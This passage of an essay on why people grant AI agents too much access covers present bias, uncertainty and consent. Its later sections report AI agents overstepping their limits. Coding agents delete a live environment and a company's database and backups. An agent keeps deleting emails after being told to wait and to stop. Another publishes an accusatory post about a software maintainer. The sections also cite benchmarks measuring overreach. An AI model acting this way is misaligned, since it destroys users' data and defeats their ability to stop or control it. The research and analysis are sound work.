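This creates a problem for the original application to privacy. Loyalty discounts and the extra $2 on the gift card are money, for which the experiment found little present bias, so something else probably explains much of that behaviour. Present bias fits delegation better, because people use an agent largely to avoid effort, and restricting its access brings some of that effort back. Certainty may matter too. In an experiment by Reddinger (2025), workers divided 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and present bias was far greater when the consequence of the choice was certain. The effort an agent saves is immediate and nearly certain, whereas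 any harm would probably come later and might not happen.

Still, the measured bias is only just large enough to change the choice in the worked example, which switches to broad access when β falls below 5/7 (about 0.71). At 0.70, broad access beats narrow access 3.7 to 3.6, and at 0.79, narrow access wins 3.4 to 2.9. This assumes that the later harm takes effort to fix, such as a wrong booking that takes an afternoon to undo. If the harm is a loss of money and people weigh it at 0.95, narrow access wins 3.1 to about 1.5. An average amount of present bias would therefore tip close decisions, but it wouldn't make most people ignore a large and obvious financial risk.

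### Where the analogy with disclosure is weak

Some of an agent's errors are obvious at once. A traveller who watches the agent select the wrong week is annoyed and has to fix the mistake within minutes. In the example, broad access loses its advantage once more than 2 of its 9 units of cost fall immediately, because those units now count in full. Participants in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) refused more requests for data after seeing an agent make mistakes, which is roughly what this would suggest. The analogy with disclosure is closest for harms that the user never sees, such as an agent reading old medical letters while it looks for a booking reference.

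The direction of the error also depends on how the product is designed. Present bias makes people favour whatever takes the least effort now, which is often granting broad access. But if an agent started with no access and the user had to enable each source separately, the same bias would lead people to grant too little and put up with worse results. It could also stop them from using agents at all, since learning to use one takes effort now and the benefits come later.

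A more basic dispute is about which of the person's preferences should count. Saying that the traveller chose wrongly means siding with the plan over the choice made on the day. O'Donoghue and Rabin do this by judging choices from the position of someone who has no decision to make yet and weighs all future periods equally. They consider this the natural perspective in most situations but admit that such comparisons are problematic in principle, because the same person has conflicting preferences at different times.

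People may also know more when the task is due than they did when they planned it. Someone who planned to restrict an agent's access can reasonably change their mind after discovering that the settings take half an hour to find. Cerrone and colleagues cite work by Strack and Taubinsky showing that a reversed choice alone isn't enough to distinguish bias from new information. Acquisti similarly wrote in 2004 that only controlled experiments over different periods could separate the causes. For agents, researchers might ask people to set permissions for a task a week ahead, then let them choose again when the task is due, making clear both times how much effort each option takes.

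### Four predictions about delegation

This view predicts that people will grant agents more access than their tasks need wherever broad access is the quicker option. Besides present bias, Acquisti and colleagues point to intangibility, meaning that people give little weight to harms they can't easily isolate or connect with a particular act of sharing. A user who receives a suspiciously well-targeted offer in June is unlikely to trace it to a mailbox they connected in March. The prediction would fail if people granted too little access about as often as too much. If they granted just as much excess access when narrowing it took no effort, present bias would be a poor explanation.

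If this view is right, people should also approve permission prompts without judging them. Reading a prompt takes a few seconds now, while a wrong approval usually does its harm later. The risk in any one approval is small, and Acquisti notes that people have trouble seeing how small risks accumulate. If each approval had an independent 1% chance of causing harm, a hundred of them would have a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. Prompts may even reassure people too much. In an experiment described in the 2015 review, participants with more explicit control over what researchers could publish about them shared more sensitive information with a wider audience. Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein (2022) note in *Privacy and Behavioral Economics* that a system can ask for consent only every so often, which limits how much repeated prompts could help people whose preferences are unsettled.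 If people refused risky requests much more often than harmless ones, that would be evidence that they do judge what they approve.

Framing and defaults should change what people delegate, even when the options stay the same. Keeping a default takes no effort, and people often read it as a recommendation. They also see changes from it as gains or losses, as the gift-card experiment showed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies that result to consent law and predicts that people will disclose far less if they must actively agree than if they must opt out, with everything else identical. This prediction follows from loss aversion and uncertain preferences as much as from present bias, so confirming it would support the behavioural economists in general more than Acquisti's model.

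Finally, experience should do little to correct these errors. People don't learn from harms that are delayed and untraceable, and they get used to intrusions that don't change. According to the 2015 review, when researchers in Helsinki installed monitoring equipment in people's homes, family members at first changed how they behaved around conversations, nudity and sex, but became less concerned over time. But the Facebook users at Carnegie Mellon became more careful over several years, and Cerrone and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of their participants anticipated the direction of their own bias, though not its full size. Changes in how people use agents will be hard to interpret, because someone who approves more requests over time may have grown careless or may have learned that the agent is reliable.

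## The view that people delegate reasonably given what they can know

A traveller who gives an agent access to a whole mailbox to save ten minutes on a booking may have decided sensibly. The time saved is certain, the danger is small and hard to estimate, and finding out more could take longer than the booking. Defenders of this view accept that people may end up worse off than they would have been with better information, but argue that they decide reasonably with the information they have.

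### A choice about risk is not a price for privacy

Solove (2021) argues in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* that someone who discloses a fact is judging the risk that a particular company will do harm with it, and that this choice does not show how much they value privacy in general. He therefore disagrees with some commentators who see people give up data for small rewards, conclude that they value privacy very little, and argue for less regulation.

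For example, a shopper might give a retailer her address for a dollar because she expects nothing worse than catalogues. She would behave very differently if a stalker asked for it. So the price she accepts reflects what she expects the retailer to do, and is weak evidence of what her address is worth to her.

Solove reinterprets several well-known results in this way. In a German experiment by Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch, nearly all the participants bought a DVD from the shop that was one euro cheaper, although it asked for their date of birth and monthly income. Three quarters of them had said they had a very strong interest in data protection. But EU law restricted what the shops could do with the data, so the buyers may have thought the risk was low. In Zeynep Tufekci's study of social media profiles, many people listed their religion, politics and sexual orientation, but the odds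 that a man gave his phone number were three times those for a woman. Women were probably avoiding unwanted contact, a harm they could easily picture.

People can also value privacy as a right without using it much themselves. A traveller who lets an agent read everything can, without contradiction, want the law to protect people who would rather not.

This argument works well against anyone who infers that people value privacy little because they disclosed information for little in return. It is less convincing as a defence of the disclosures themselves. If every choice belongs only to its own context, even a careless choice could hardly ever conflict with what the person said earlier. Solove also describes people as making hasty decisions about risk, and behavioural economists would agree. "People make choices on the fly, in a snap judgment," he writes, and he expects the same person to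 decide differently at another time even if the risks are identical.

### When reading the terms isn't worth the time

Solove also argues that people do so little to protect themselves because it would take too much time. Skipping any one privacy notice looks careless, but he cites an estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor that reading every relevant notice would take a person about 201 hours a year, or 33 minutes a day.

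Reading is worthwhile only if the effort it takes is less than the chance that it changes what you do multiplied by the benefit if it does. With a privacy policy, that chance is often close to zero, because you can only accept the whole policy or go without the service.

Even a clearly written policy may make little difference to what people think they have authorised. Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed people either vague or precise descriptions of how companies such as Google used their data. Participants tended to think they had authorised the practices whichever version they read. They also rated automated analysis of their email 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, but only about 35% would pay anything for a service without it. The median amount those people would pay was $15 a year.

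Solove adds that reading wouldn't tell people what they most need to know. Harm often comes from combining many harmless facts, and even experts can't always predict what the combination will reveal. He gave up opting out of mailed catalogues because they kept multiplying, and he considers this kind of resignation rational. He also argues that removing people's biases would do little to protect them. In one experiment, shoppers who saw information about privacy protections paid an average of $15.88 for a vibrator, compared with $15.26 on a site without that information. The difference was only 4% for a purchase most people would want to keep private, though the shoppers may not have been very worried.

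The argument applies only partly to agents. Most people use a few agents rather than hundreds of websites, so half an hour of reading could serve for a year of tasks. Reading can also lead users to change their settings. For example, a user who learns that ChatGPT can ask before every app action can turn that setting on. Suppose reading takes 30 minutes and a better setting would save five hours of trouble. If there is a 5% chance that reading leads to the better setting, it saves 15 minutes on average, and the user is better off skipping it. At 20%, it saves an hour on average. Users therefore have a better reason to ignore terms that nobody can negotiate than to ignore controls that work.

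### How an unknown risk produces a hyperbolic curve

The case for present bias rests partly on how people's choices change when two rewards are both pushed further into the future. The essay *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) describes an example from the psychologist George Ainslie. Many people prefer $50 now to $100 in six months, but they don't prefer $50 in three months to $100 in nine. A person who discounts at a constant rate could not make both choices. In 1998, the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou showed that an unbiased person could make both if they were unsure how likely the money was to arrive.

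Suppose something can go wrong at a constant rate λ (lambda) per month. The chance that nothing has gone wrong by month t is then e^(−λt). If people know λ, this gives ordinary discounting at a constant rate.

Now suppose that the rate is constant but unknown. Sozou assumed that beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so low rates seem most plausible and higher ones steadily less so. The density of these beliefs is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). To find the overall chance that nothing has gone wrong, average e^(−λt) over every possible rate:

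S(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

This curve is hyperbolic, although every curve that went into the average was exponential. This is because a deal still in place after 80 months probably has a low risk, so it will probably last until month 100 as well. The discount rate should therefore be lower for the distant future than for the next few months.

With k = 0.25 per month, $100 in six months is worth 100/2.5 = $40, so $50 now is better. But $50 in three months is worth $28.60 and $100 in nine months is worth $30.80, so the later payment is better. These are the choices in Ainslie's example.

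The same formula gives the chance that a connected mailbox has caused no harm by month t. If it has caused none by then, the user's best estimate of the monthly risk falls from k to k/(1 + kt).

Sozou's explanation requires people to value a delayed reward only by their estimate of the chance of getting it. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that this leaves no role for a dislike of waiting. Some evidence suggests people estimate the chance this way. According to Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, Takahashi and colleagues found that people's estimated chance of receiving a delayed reward falls hyperbolically as the delay grows. People whose estimates fell faster also discounted delayed rewards more steeply.

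### Which observation would separate the two explanations

Both explanations predict that people asked on a single day will be less patient about near rewards than distant ones. They differ on what the same person will choose when asked again later about the same dates. In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) point out that Sozou's model can't explain why someone plans to do an unpleasant task on 1 April and then postpones it when the day comes.

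In the example above, the person planned to wait nine months for $100 rather than take $50 after three. If three months pass and nothing goes wrong, their estimate of the monthly risk falls from 0.25 to about 0.14. The $100, now six months away, is then worth about $54 to them, so they still prefer to wait. Someone with enough present bias would switch to the $50 because it is now immediate.

If a person switches towards the immediate option as its date arrives, having learned only that nothing has gone wrong, that would favour present bias. Keeping to the plan would favour Sozou's explanation.

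In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) ran experiments that distinguished these patterns. At least half of the participants were time consistent: they did not reverse their choices about given dates as those dates approached. Only three quarters of these people were also stationary, making the same choice when both rewards were moved further away. The other quarter behaved as Sozou's model predicts, treating near and distant rewards differently without reversing their plans. About half of the people who reversed their choices had stationary preferences, which present bias doesn't predict. Halevy concludes that the results challenge the idea that present bias is the main source of such reversals.

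A real reversal can also occur without bias. Dasgupta and Maskin imagine a blackbird choosing between raspberries and blackberries. The blackberries are more nourishing but usually ripen later. Either fruit might ripen early, and that chance adds more to the value of the blackberries because they are the better food. As days pass and neither ripens, the blackberries lose more of their appeal, and the bird may sensibly switch to the raspberries. Similarly, a traveller might expect that an easy way to restrict an agent's access will appear before a trip, and could sensibly change plans as the trip nears and none has appeared.

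*Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, by Strack and Taubinsky, examines when researchers can detect bias in people who learn something between two choices. For a broad class of preferences, people's behaviour rules out consistency only if they always reverse their earlier ranking of two options, which researchers rarely observe. The paper also finds that researchers can identify inconsistency when they can measure people's preferences in money.

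### Paying to commit or paying to wait

In the experiment reported in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone used prices to test whether people want flexibility in a decision about privacy. People who expect to give in to temptation should pay to commit themselves in advance, while people who are unsure of the risk should pay to keep their options open until they know more. Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice reversal without temptation*, had already found both widespread reversals and demand for flexibility in an experiment that compared people's plans with what they later did.

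The survey company Qualtrics recruited participants across the United States, and 357 gave valid responses. They answered a short survey about spending, including a question about their favourite coffee drink, and then chose between two Starbucks vouchers as their reward. One was worth $5. The other was worth $7, but with it the participant's name and favourite drink would appear on a promotional website. Participants could choose immediately or wait a week for an email with more details about the website. All vouchers were due a week after that email, so deciding early didn't bring the reward sooner.

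In the control group, waiting was free. In the second group, waiting reduced either voucher by $1, so choosing to wait meant paying for flexibility. In the third group, deciding immediately reduced either voucher by $1, so locking in the private voucher meant paying for commitment.

| Group | Private voucher now | Disclosure voucher now | Decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (119 people) | 30 (25%) | 63 (53%) | 26 (22%) |
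| Waiting costs $1 (118) | 24 (20%) | 77 (65%) | 17 (14%) |
| Deciding now costs $1 (120) | 12 (10%) | 35 (29%) | 73 (61%) |

About 14% of people (only 17) paid for flexibility, and 10% (12) paid to commit to privacy. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.3, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Cofone puts more weight on how each charge changed behaviour. Charging for an early decision raised the share who waited from 22% to 61% and cut the share who locked in privacy from 25% to 10%. Both changes were statistically significant. Charging for waiting reduced the share who waited from 22% to 14%, which was not significant (p = 0.14). Cofone concludes that participants valued flexibility more than commitment, and therefore that uncertainty explains their choices better than temptation does.

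However, a preference for money could produce much of this pattern. When waiting paid an extra dollar, anyone who didn't mind answering an email had a reason to wait. The share who waited also had much more room to rise from 22% than to fall. And if we include the people who chose the disclosure voucher, 47 of 120 (39%) gave up a dollar to decide immediately, compared with the 14% who gave up a dollar to wait. Cofone has a reason to exclude them, since someone resisting temptation would lock in the private voucher. But many participants apparently just wanted to be finished, and Cofone acknowledges that returning to the decision later was a nuisance.

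The experiment could also have missed present bias. It would not detect naive present bias, because people who don't foresee their own temptation won't pay to prevent it. Nobody chose with an immediate reward in front of them, and a name and a coffee order are not very sensitive. In the published materials, the opening screen and the control group's later email also mention vouchers of $6 and $9 instead of $5 and $7. If participants saw those figures, the control group is a less reliable baseline.

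Cofone's other evidence is informal but quite persuasive. People who struggle with a diet make resolutions and break them, but social media users don't typically resolve to stop sharing data and then fail. They more often complain of being surprised, as when an advert follows them from one device to another. In a survey by the Pew Research Center, 67% of US adults said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their data.

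Cofone limits the conclusion to the temptation to disclose data. People could still be tempted to use an application that then collects their data under uncertain conditions. This exception matters a great deal for agents, because the traveller is tempted to have someone else do the booking.

### A certain saving and an unknown risk

Suppose that connecting a mailbox saves the traveller two hours a year, and that a serious misuse of it would take 40 hours to sort out. The traveller has only a rough idea of the monthly risk, with mean k. The chance of harm within a year is 1 − 1/(1 + 12k).

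| Mean estimate of monthly risk (k) | Chance of harm in a year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 28 minutes |
| 0.4% | 4.6% | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 1% | 10.7% | 4 hours 17 minutes |

Connecting the mailbox is worthwhile in the first two rows but not in the third. A traveller can't look up k, and three sensible people could hold these three estimates, so someone who connects everything and someone who refuses may both be reasoning well. All three might truthfully say in a survey that they worry about AI agents reading their mail.

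People who are uncertain also have a reason to prefer arrangements they can undo. The traveller might connect the mailbox for one trip and disconnect it if they learn of a problem. This is sensible only if they would learn of it in time to limit the damage.

The calculation assumes that the traveller has thought about the risk at all. It also leaves out easy precautions. A traveller who is uncertain about the risk may reasonably accept it in exchange for a benefit. But if they could forward the one relevant email in 30 seconds and save nearly as much time, connecting the whole mailbox would add risk for almost no extra benefit, which would be hard to justify even at the lowest risk in the table.

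### Why ignorance doesn't explain the effect of framing

Behavioural economists can accept nearly all of this but still object that ignorance doesn't fully account for people's choices. Ignorance would make people's guesses about the risk vary, but it can't explain why comparable groups choose differently when only the wording or the starting point changes, as they did in the gift-card experiment.

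Solove himself also cites Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein's finding that people would pay about $5 a month for data privacy but wanted $80 a month to give it up. Uncertainty about the risk can't by itself explain this gap, because the risk is the same whether people are buying privacy or selling it.

Someone defending the view that people delegate reasonably could reply that a starting point can convey information, as when people take a default for a recommendation. Someone who can't tell which of two options is better may also have good reason to keep the one they already have. This could explain why so few shoppers swapped cards, although their choices would then reveal little about what they wanted. Most people may also be nearly indifferent, so that a slight push changes their choice but leaves them hardly worse off. That fits poorly with the hypothetical version of the gift-card experiment,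 where most people valued privacy at either almost nothing or far more than the sum on offer.

The objection holds only if uninformed users err in different directions. If a company describes its agent in reassuring terms and rarely publicises its failures, reasonable users may all underestimate the risk. They would then tend to grant too much access even without present bias, and better information would help them more than a commitment device. A finding that people grant agents too much access therefore couldn't settle the dispute by itself.

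Solove accepts that framing affects people's choices. He considers the case that behaviour is distorted clearly stronger than the claim that behaviour reveals what privacy is worth, and argues only that correcting the distortions wouldn't protect people very well. The claim that people delegate reasonably is stronger than his. If it is true, users will grant less access when they learn that an agent is riskier or when the data are more sensitive, and they won't grant more because a designer has reordered the same options.

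## The view that no one can know in advance what is being delegated

The calculations above assume we know what kind of event the danger is, but not how likely it is. On another view, when the traveller types "book my trip", nobody can even list what the agent will do, because it picks each step after seeing the result of the last one. People always consent to an act under some description, and most of the agent's acts can't be described yet when the traveller gives the instruction.

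*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that one high-level task may set off cascades of smaller actions across several services and other agents. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) similarly argues that someone who lets a company train a model on their writing can't learn in advance how their style will appear in its output, since the people who built the model can't predict that either. Such permission may therefore fail to meet the requirement in EU data protection law that consent be "specific".

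If this view is right, reading more before delegating wouldn't help much, because the missing information doesn't exist yet. People should also grant too little access about as often as too much. And they should make better decisions when an agent asks about a particular flight than when it asks for a general permission.

### What stays open until the agent is working

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list what is off-limits, so an agent has to infer the limits of a task from context. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much loose instructions matter on 69 software maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it described the action, how precisely it identified the target, and how far-reaching the consequences would be. Five combinations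 of model and harness ran every version with permission prompts switched off.

The precision of the target mattered most.

| Among runs in which the agent acted | Target named exactly | Vaguest target |
|---|---|---|
| Did the right thing and nothing more | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Changed the wrong object | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Did more than the task required | 31.4% | 87.0% |

Users can therefore remove much of the uncertainty by naming the file, which takes only a few words. But agents often did too much even when the instruction specified the exact target, though some of those instructions were vague about the action. Most of the models tested were small ones like Claude Haiku 4.5, so the best current agents may do better.

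An agent also comes across tools and data as it works. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email. The contact record the agent already has is enough, but it also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. *OverAct* (2026) examines the same tendency by looking at which tools agents call beyond the smallest set needed for the job.

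Cao and colleagues built 648 tasks with a tempting but unnecessary shortcut of this kind and tested 13 models on them. The most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. They could have avoided most of this overstepping, because on 86% of the tasks at least one run succeeded without it. These rates are weak evidence about everyday use, where many tasks offer no such shortcut.

Agents' plans also change partway through a task. In the same experiments, agents tended to collect excess data in the first half of a task, and to widen the task or continue past its end in the second half. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) quotes former OpenAI engineer Shyamal Anadkat, who warns that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all 20 steps right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Each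 wrong step also changes what the agent reads next.

Agents sometimes change plans in ways that are hard to imagine beforehand. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that submitted a contribution to a software project. When a maintainer rejected the contribution for being AI-generated, the agent looked him up and published a post accusing him of discrimination.

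Agents can also pass work to other agents. The traveller's agent might ask a hotel's agent to hold a room, and send it the traveller's passport details. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* says that if the traveller then withdraws permission, the hotel's agent may keep acting on it, and whoever received the details may already have stored them. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Cao and colleagues tested one agent at a time, and Wang and colleagues left out failures that happen entirely among agents.

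### Access that outlives its purpose

Wang and colleagues built a taxonomy of how interactions between people and AI systems fail. They drew on two public databases of AI incidents, kept the 695 cases in which the failure arose between a deployed system and the people using or encountering it, and sorted these into 12 overlapping kinds. In 44 of the incidents, permission that someone had given for one purpose carried over into other activities.

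In one case, in December 2025, Amazon assigned its coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in, which took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. In another case, Microsoft Copilot kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them.

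In a far larger group of 261 incidents, the system went beyond what the user understood they had delegated in the current task. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Only 91 of these incidents involved systems that took the lead in the work. Others involved simpler tools, such as an image generator that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. All these counts cover what the press and the databases recorded, so they don't measure how often agents fail.

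Lingering access is also a different problem from an unsettled plan. A coding agent working for the company PocketOS used an access token that was issued for managing internet domains but could also destroy live data. The agent deleted the company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. Nobody could have predicted that particular command, but the token's permissions were fixed before the agent started, so someone could have discovered this part of the danger by checking them.

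### How often agents exceed an ordinary request

The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and subject to their control. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that an AI agent that exceeds its authority has therefore failed, even if it does no other harm. In their hypothetical example, a user asks which emails she could delete, and the agent deletes some. The emails were only promotions, but she had not delegated the decision to delete them.

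To measure this, Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases from news reports, online forums, research, and legal and policy documents. For each case they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions would go beyond it. They then varied the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent to produce 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and healthcare. The agent could always finish the task within its limits, but nothing blocked it from exceeding them. A simulated user answered the agent's questions but never volunteered information.

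Twelve of the fourteen kinds of pressure were ordinary. The table gives an invented example of each from the conference trip.

| Ordinary pressure | Example |
|---|---|
| Unclear extent | "Sort out my travel" may or may not include the hotel |
| Two plausible readings | "Next Friday" could mean either of two dates |
| An expired instruction | The agent's memory still holds "book business class", from an old job |
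| Conflicting goals | The cheapest flight isn't the fastest |
| Conflicting permissions | A standing rule allows purchases, but today's request is only to compare fares |
| Leftovers from another session | Passenger details from a family holiday look relevant |
| Too much material | A limit set early on gets lost among thousands of emails |
| Something tempting nearby | An urgent unpaid bill sits beside the registration email |
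| An inconvenient proper route | The employer's booking form takes ten steps, and a saved card takes one |
| Changed software | A button that used to reserve a fare now buys it |
| Changed social setting | A client joins an email thread that used to be private |
| Persuasion without authority | A hotel clerk insists that guests always book the dinner too |

The researchers ran every task once with each of 24 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents overreached in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations. The overall rate includes 118 tasks containing malicious text, which agents resisted somewhat better than ordinary pressure. In the 87 ordinary-pressure tasks that had a malicious counterpart, the rate was 23.5%.

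Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect overreach in one. This probably overstates the risk in everyday use, since they built the tasks from known failures and put the agent under pressure in each. But the results also suggest that users may not notice overreach. Agents finished 92% of the tasks, and 19.1% of those successful runs involved overreach, so a traveller can infer little from a correct booking about how the agent made it.

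Agents overreached less when they consulted the user before finishing (14.0% of runs, against 21.6%). Asking may not be the cause, since agents might ask more often when a limit is easy to recognise. In 68% of the runs with both a question and overreach, the agent asked only after first overreaching.

Repeated runs are the best evidence on whether anyone could have known in advance that an agent would overreach. The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times with each of the 24 combinations, for 720 pairings of task and agent. The agent overreached at least once in 24.3% of the pairings. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of overreach, it would have done so in about 47%. This comparison is rough because the 30 tasks may differ from the rest, but it suggests that overreach is concentrated in particular pairings. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern in the three models that overstepped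 most. When one of these models overstepped at least once on a task, it did so in about 83% to 86% of its attempts at that task.

So even if an agent's path isn't settled when the user presses enter, someone who had watched it attempt the same task could often predict whether it would overstep. Most users haven't watched, so they really don't know what to expect, but developers and testers could reduce that ignorance.

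### An agent that was told to wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to", according to the post that Willison reproduced. The agent started deleting emails anyway. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, but it kept going. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini.

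Wang and colleagues report that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete them.

Yue blamed the size of the inbox. When the record of a session grows too long for the model to read at once, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which is called compaction. Yue said her instruction to wait got lost in this step, but she wasn't sure this was the whole explanation. She had earlier deleted all the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but thought she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

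Yue's instruction was correct, and clear enough that any human assistant would have understood it. The agent's deletions went against it, and better wording wouldn't have helped if compaction removed the instruction. But Yue had also made two judgements. One was to trust a routine because it had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which she later called a "rookie mistake". If that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, she couldn't have learned from those weeks what compaction would do.

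Yue also relied on a sentence in the prompt to stop the agent from deleting emails, when the software already allowed it to. Suggesting deletions only requires reading the emails. Where an email tool offers read-only access, choosing it makes deletion impossible, whatever happens to the prompt. Yue granted more access than the task needed, and she could have seen this without knowing anything about compaction.

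Yue had spent weeks testing the agent and had tried to remove instructions that might make it act on its own, so this doesn't look like present bias. Despite her expertise and these precautions, she didn't foresee how the agent would go wrong, which fits the view that no one can know in advance what is being delegated. However, she could have foreseen that an agent able to delete email might delete some.

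Whether the agent departed from its instruction and whether the person misjudged are separate questions in other cases too.

| Case | Did the instruction permit the act? | What the person could have considered beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | No | Whether the agent needed the power to delete |
| The journalist's eggs | No | Whether finding prices required a way to pay |
| The PocketOS database | No | What else the access token allowed |
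| An order to delete "the old one" | Unclear | Which item to name |

A user can judge well and still have an agent exceed its instructions. If the user knows that the agent sometimes does this, giving it a task where the harm would be negligible is a reasonable choice. Giving the same agent the only copy of a database is probably a poor one, even if nothing goes wrong.

### Lawyers, builders and agents

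People also hire lawyers without knowing what letters the lawyers will write, and builders without choosing every pipe fitting. They judge the likely range of outcomes and agree to that. If this is enough for meaningful consent, unpredictable steps can't by themselves make consent to an AI agent meaningless.

Unforeseen steps can be welcome. Bret Greenstein of the consulting firm West Monroe told Goldman about an agent that arranged for a dry cleaner to collect his clothes, settled the details by email, and watched a doorbell camera to confirm the pickup. Few people would think to list the camera among the permitted steps, but Greenstein told the story to show how appealing delegation can be.

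This comparison shows that people can sometimes judge what they are delegating. The traveller doesn't know which flight the agent will choose but can set a maximum price. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, told Goldman that agents are fine for simple, low-stakes work with a high tolerance for error. For such work, users don't need to predict the steps, because they could accept even a bad result.

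The likely range of outcomes is harder to judge for an agent than for a builder, though. A builder who did good work next door will probably do good work here, but an agent's good record in one product may not carry over to another that uses the same model. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol in three harnesses, and it overreached in about 14% of runs in two of them and 18.9% in the third.

People also expect a builder to take more care near a gas main, but the agents tested by Ji and colleagues were almost as likely to act when a mistake would be widespread and irreversible (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). In matched tasks, Zhang and colleagues found overreach in 17.9% of runs when it would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. One of the four models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, overreached less when harm would follow.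 If most agents take little extra care when the stakes rise, people who judge them by their record on small tasks will be too confident about large ones.

People also have less time to step in when an AI agent makes a mistake. A builder needs a while to knock down the wrong wall, but the PocketOS database was gone in seconds. Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which people could see a failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of them involved systems working with high autonomy. Lawyers also owe their clients duties that don't depend on what the client agreed to.

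These differences are reasons to give an agent less latitude than a trusted professional, and users can do that without predicting its steps. For example, an agent with read-only access to an inbox can't delete the emails in it, even if its plans change.

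## Whether people can tell what access a task needs

Read-only access protects an inbox only if the user realises the task needs nothing more. Researchers can test this judgement by showing people a task and a list of the data an agent requests, then comparing what people allow with what the task needs. If ignorance is the only problem, people would share unneeded data only when they think the task needs it.

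### Training an assistant to share the right data

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Yuhao Wu and colleagues asked people in the United States to imagine that they were training a futuristic personal assistant. They recruited 205 participants through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research, and dropped two for invalid responses. The other 203 each answered five questions about which tools and data the assistant would need for a request, and 20 about whether it could share particular data with a tool. For the sharing questions, participants could tell the assistant to always share, share this time but ask again, refuse this time but ask again, or never share.

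The requests covered eight areas of life, from entertainment to finance. In five of the 20 permission questions, the researchers added data that the task did not need.

The study design encouraged participants to be cautious. They first answered questions about how much privacy mattered to them and what worried them about it, because earlier research had found that such questions make people more careful. Every permission question also came with a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data.

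Wu and colleagues found that no participant chose appropriately for every type of data, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of types. Almost all participants shared something the task didn't need (97%), and almost as many withheld something it did need (91%), but sharing too much was substantially more common than sharing too little.

This lean towards sharing is what we would expect if people misjudge predictably. It fits less well with the view that nobody can know what they are delegating, which predicts errors in both directions and better decisions about specific requests. These requests were specific because each named the data and the tool.

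Present bias is a poor explanation for the result, however, because refusing took no more effort than allowing, and allowing did not get participants a finished booking. Participants may have assumed that the assistant had a reason to ask. That was usually a good assumption, since in 15 of the 20 questions the assistant asked only for data that the task needed. Someone who approved nearly everything would have been right most of the time but would still have shared nearly all of the unneeded data.

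### Unneeded data that people recognised as unneeded

Wu and colleagues also compared each permission with the participant's own judgement of whether the task needed the data. The table adds together the two answers that allowed sharing.

| Did the task need the data? | Did the participant think so? | Shared | Share that chose "always" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 88.9% | 41.8% |
| Yes | No | 67.1% | 31.1% |
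| No | Yes | 78.4% | 30.2% |
| No | No | 37.6% | 16.6% |

Not knowing what a task needs clearly contributes to oversharing. Participants shared about 78% of the unneeded data they believed was needed, but only about 38% of the unneeded data they had correctly judged unnecessary. If ignorance were the whole explanation, they should have shared almost none of the data they judged unnecessary.

Slips, such as clicking the wrong answer, may explain some of it. Participants refused to share about 11% of the data that they correctly believed was needed. If slips are about equally likely in both directions, they can account for at most 11 of the 38 percentage points, and probably fewer, since some of those refusals must have been deliberate. In almost 17% of cases, participants told the assistant that it could always share data they had judged unnecessary, which is a standing rule rather than a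 single lapse.

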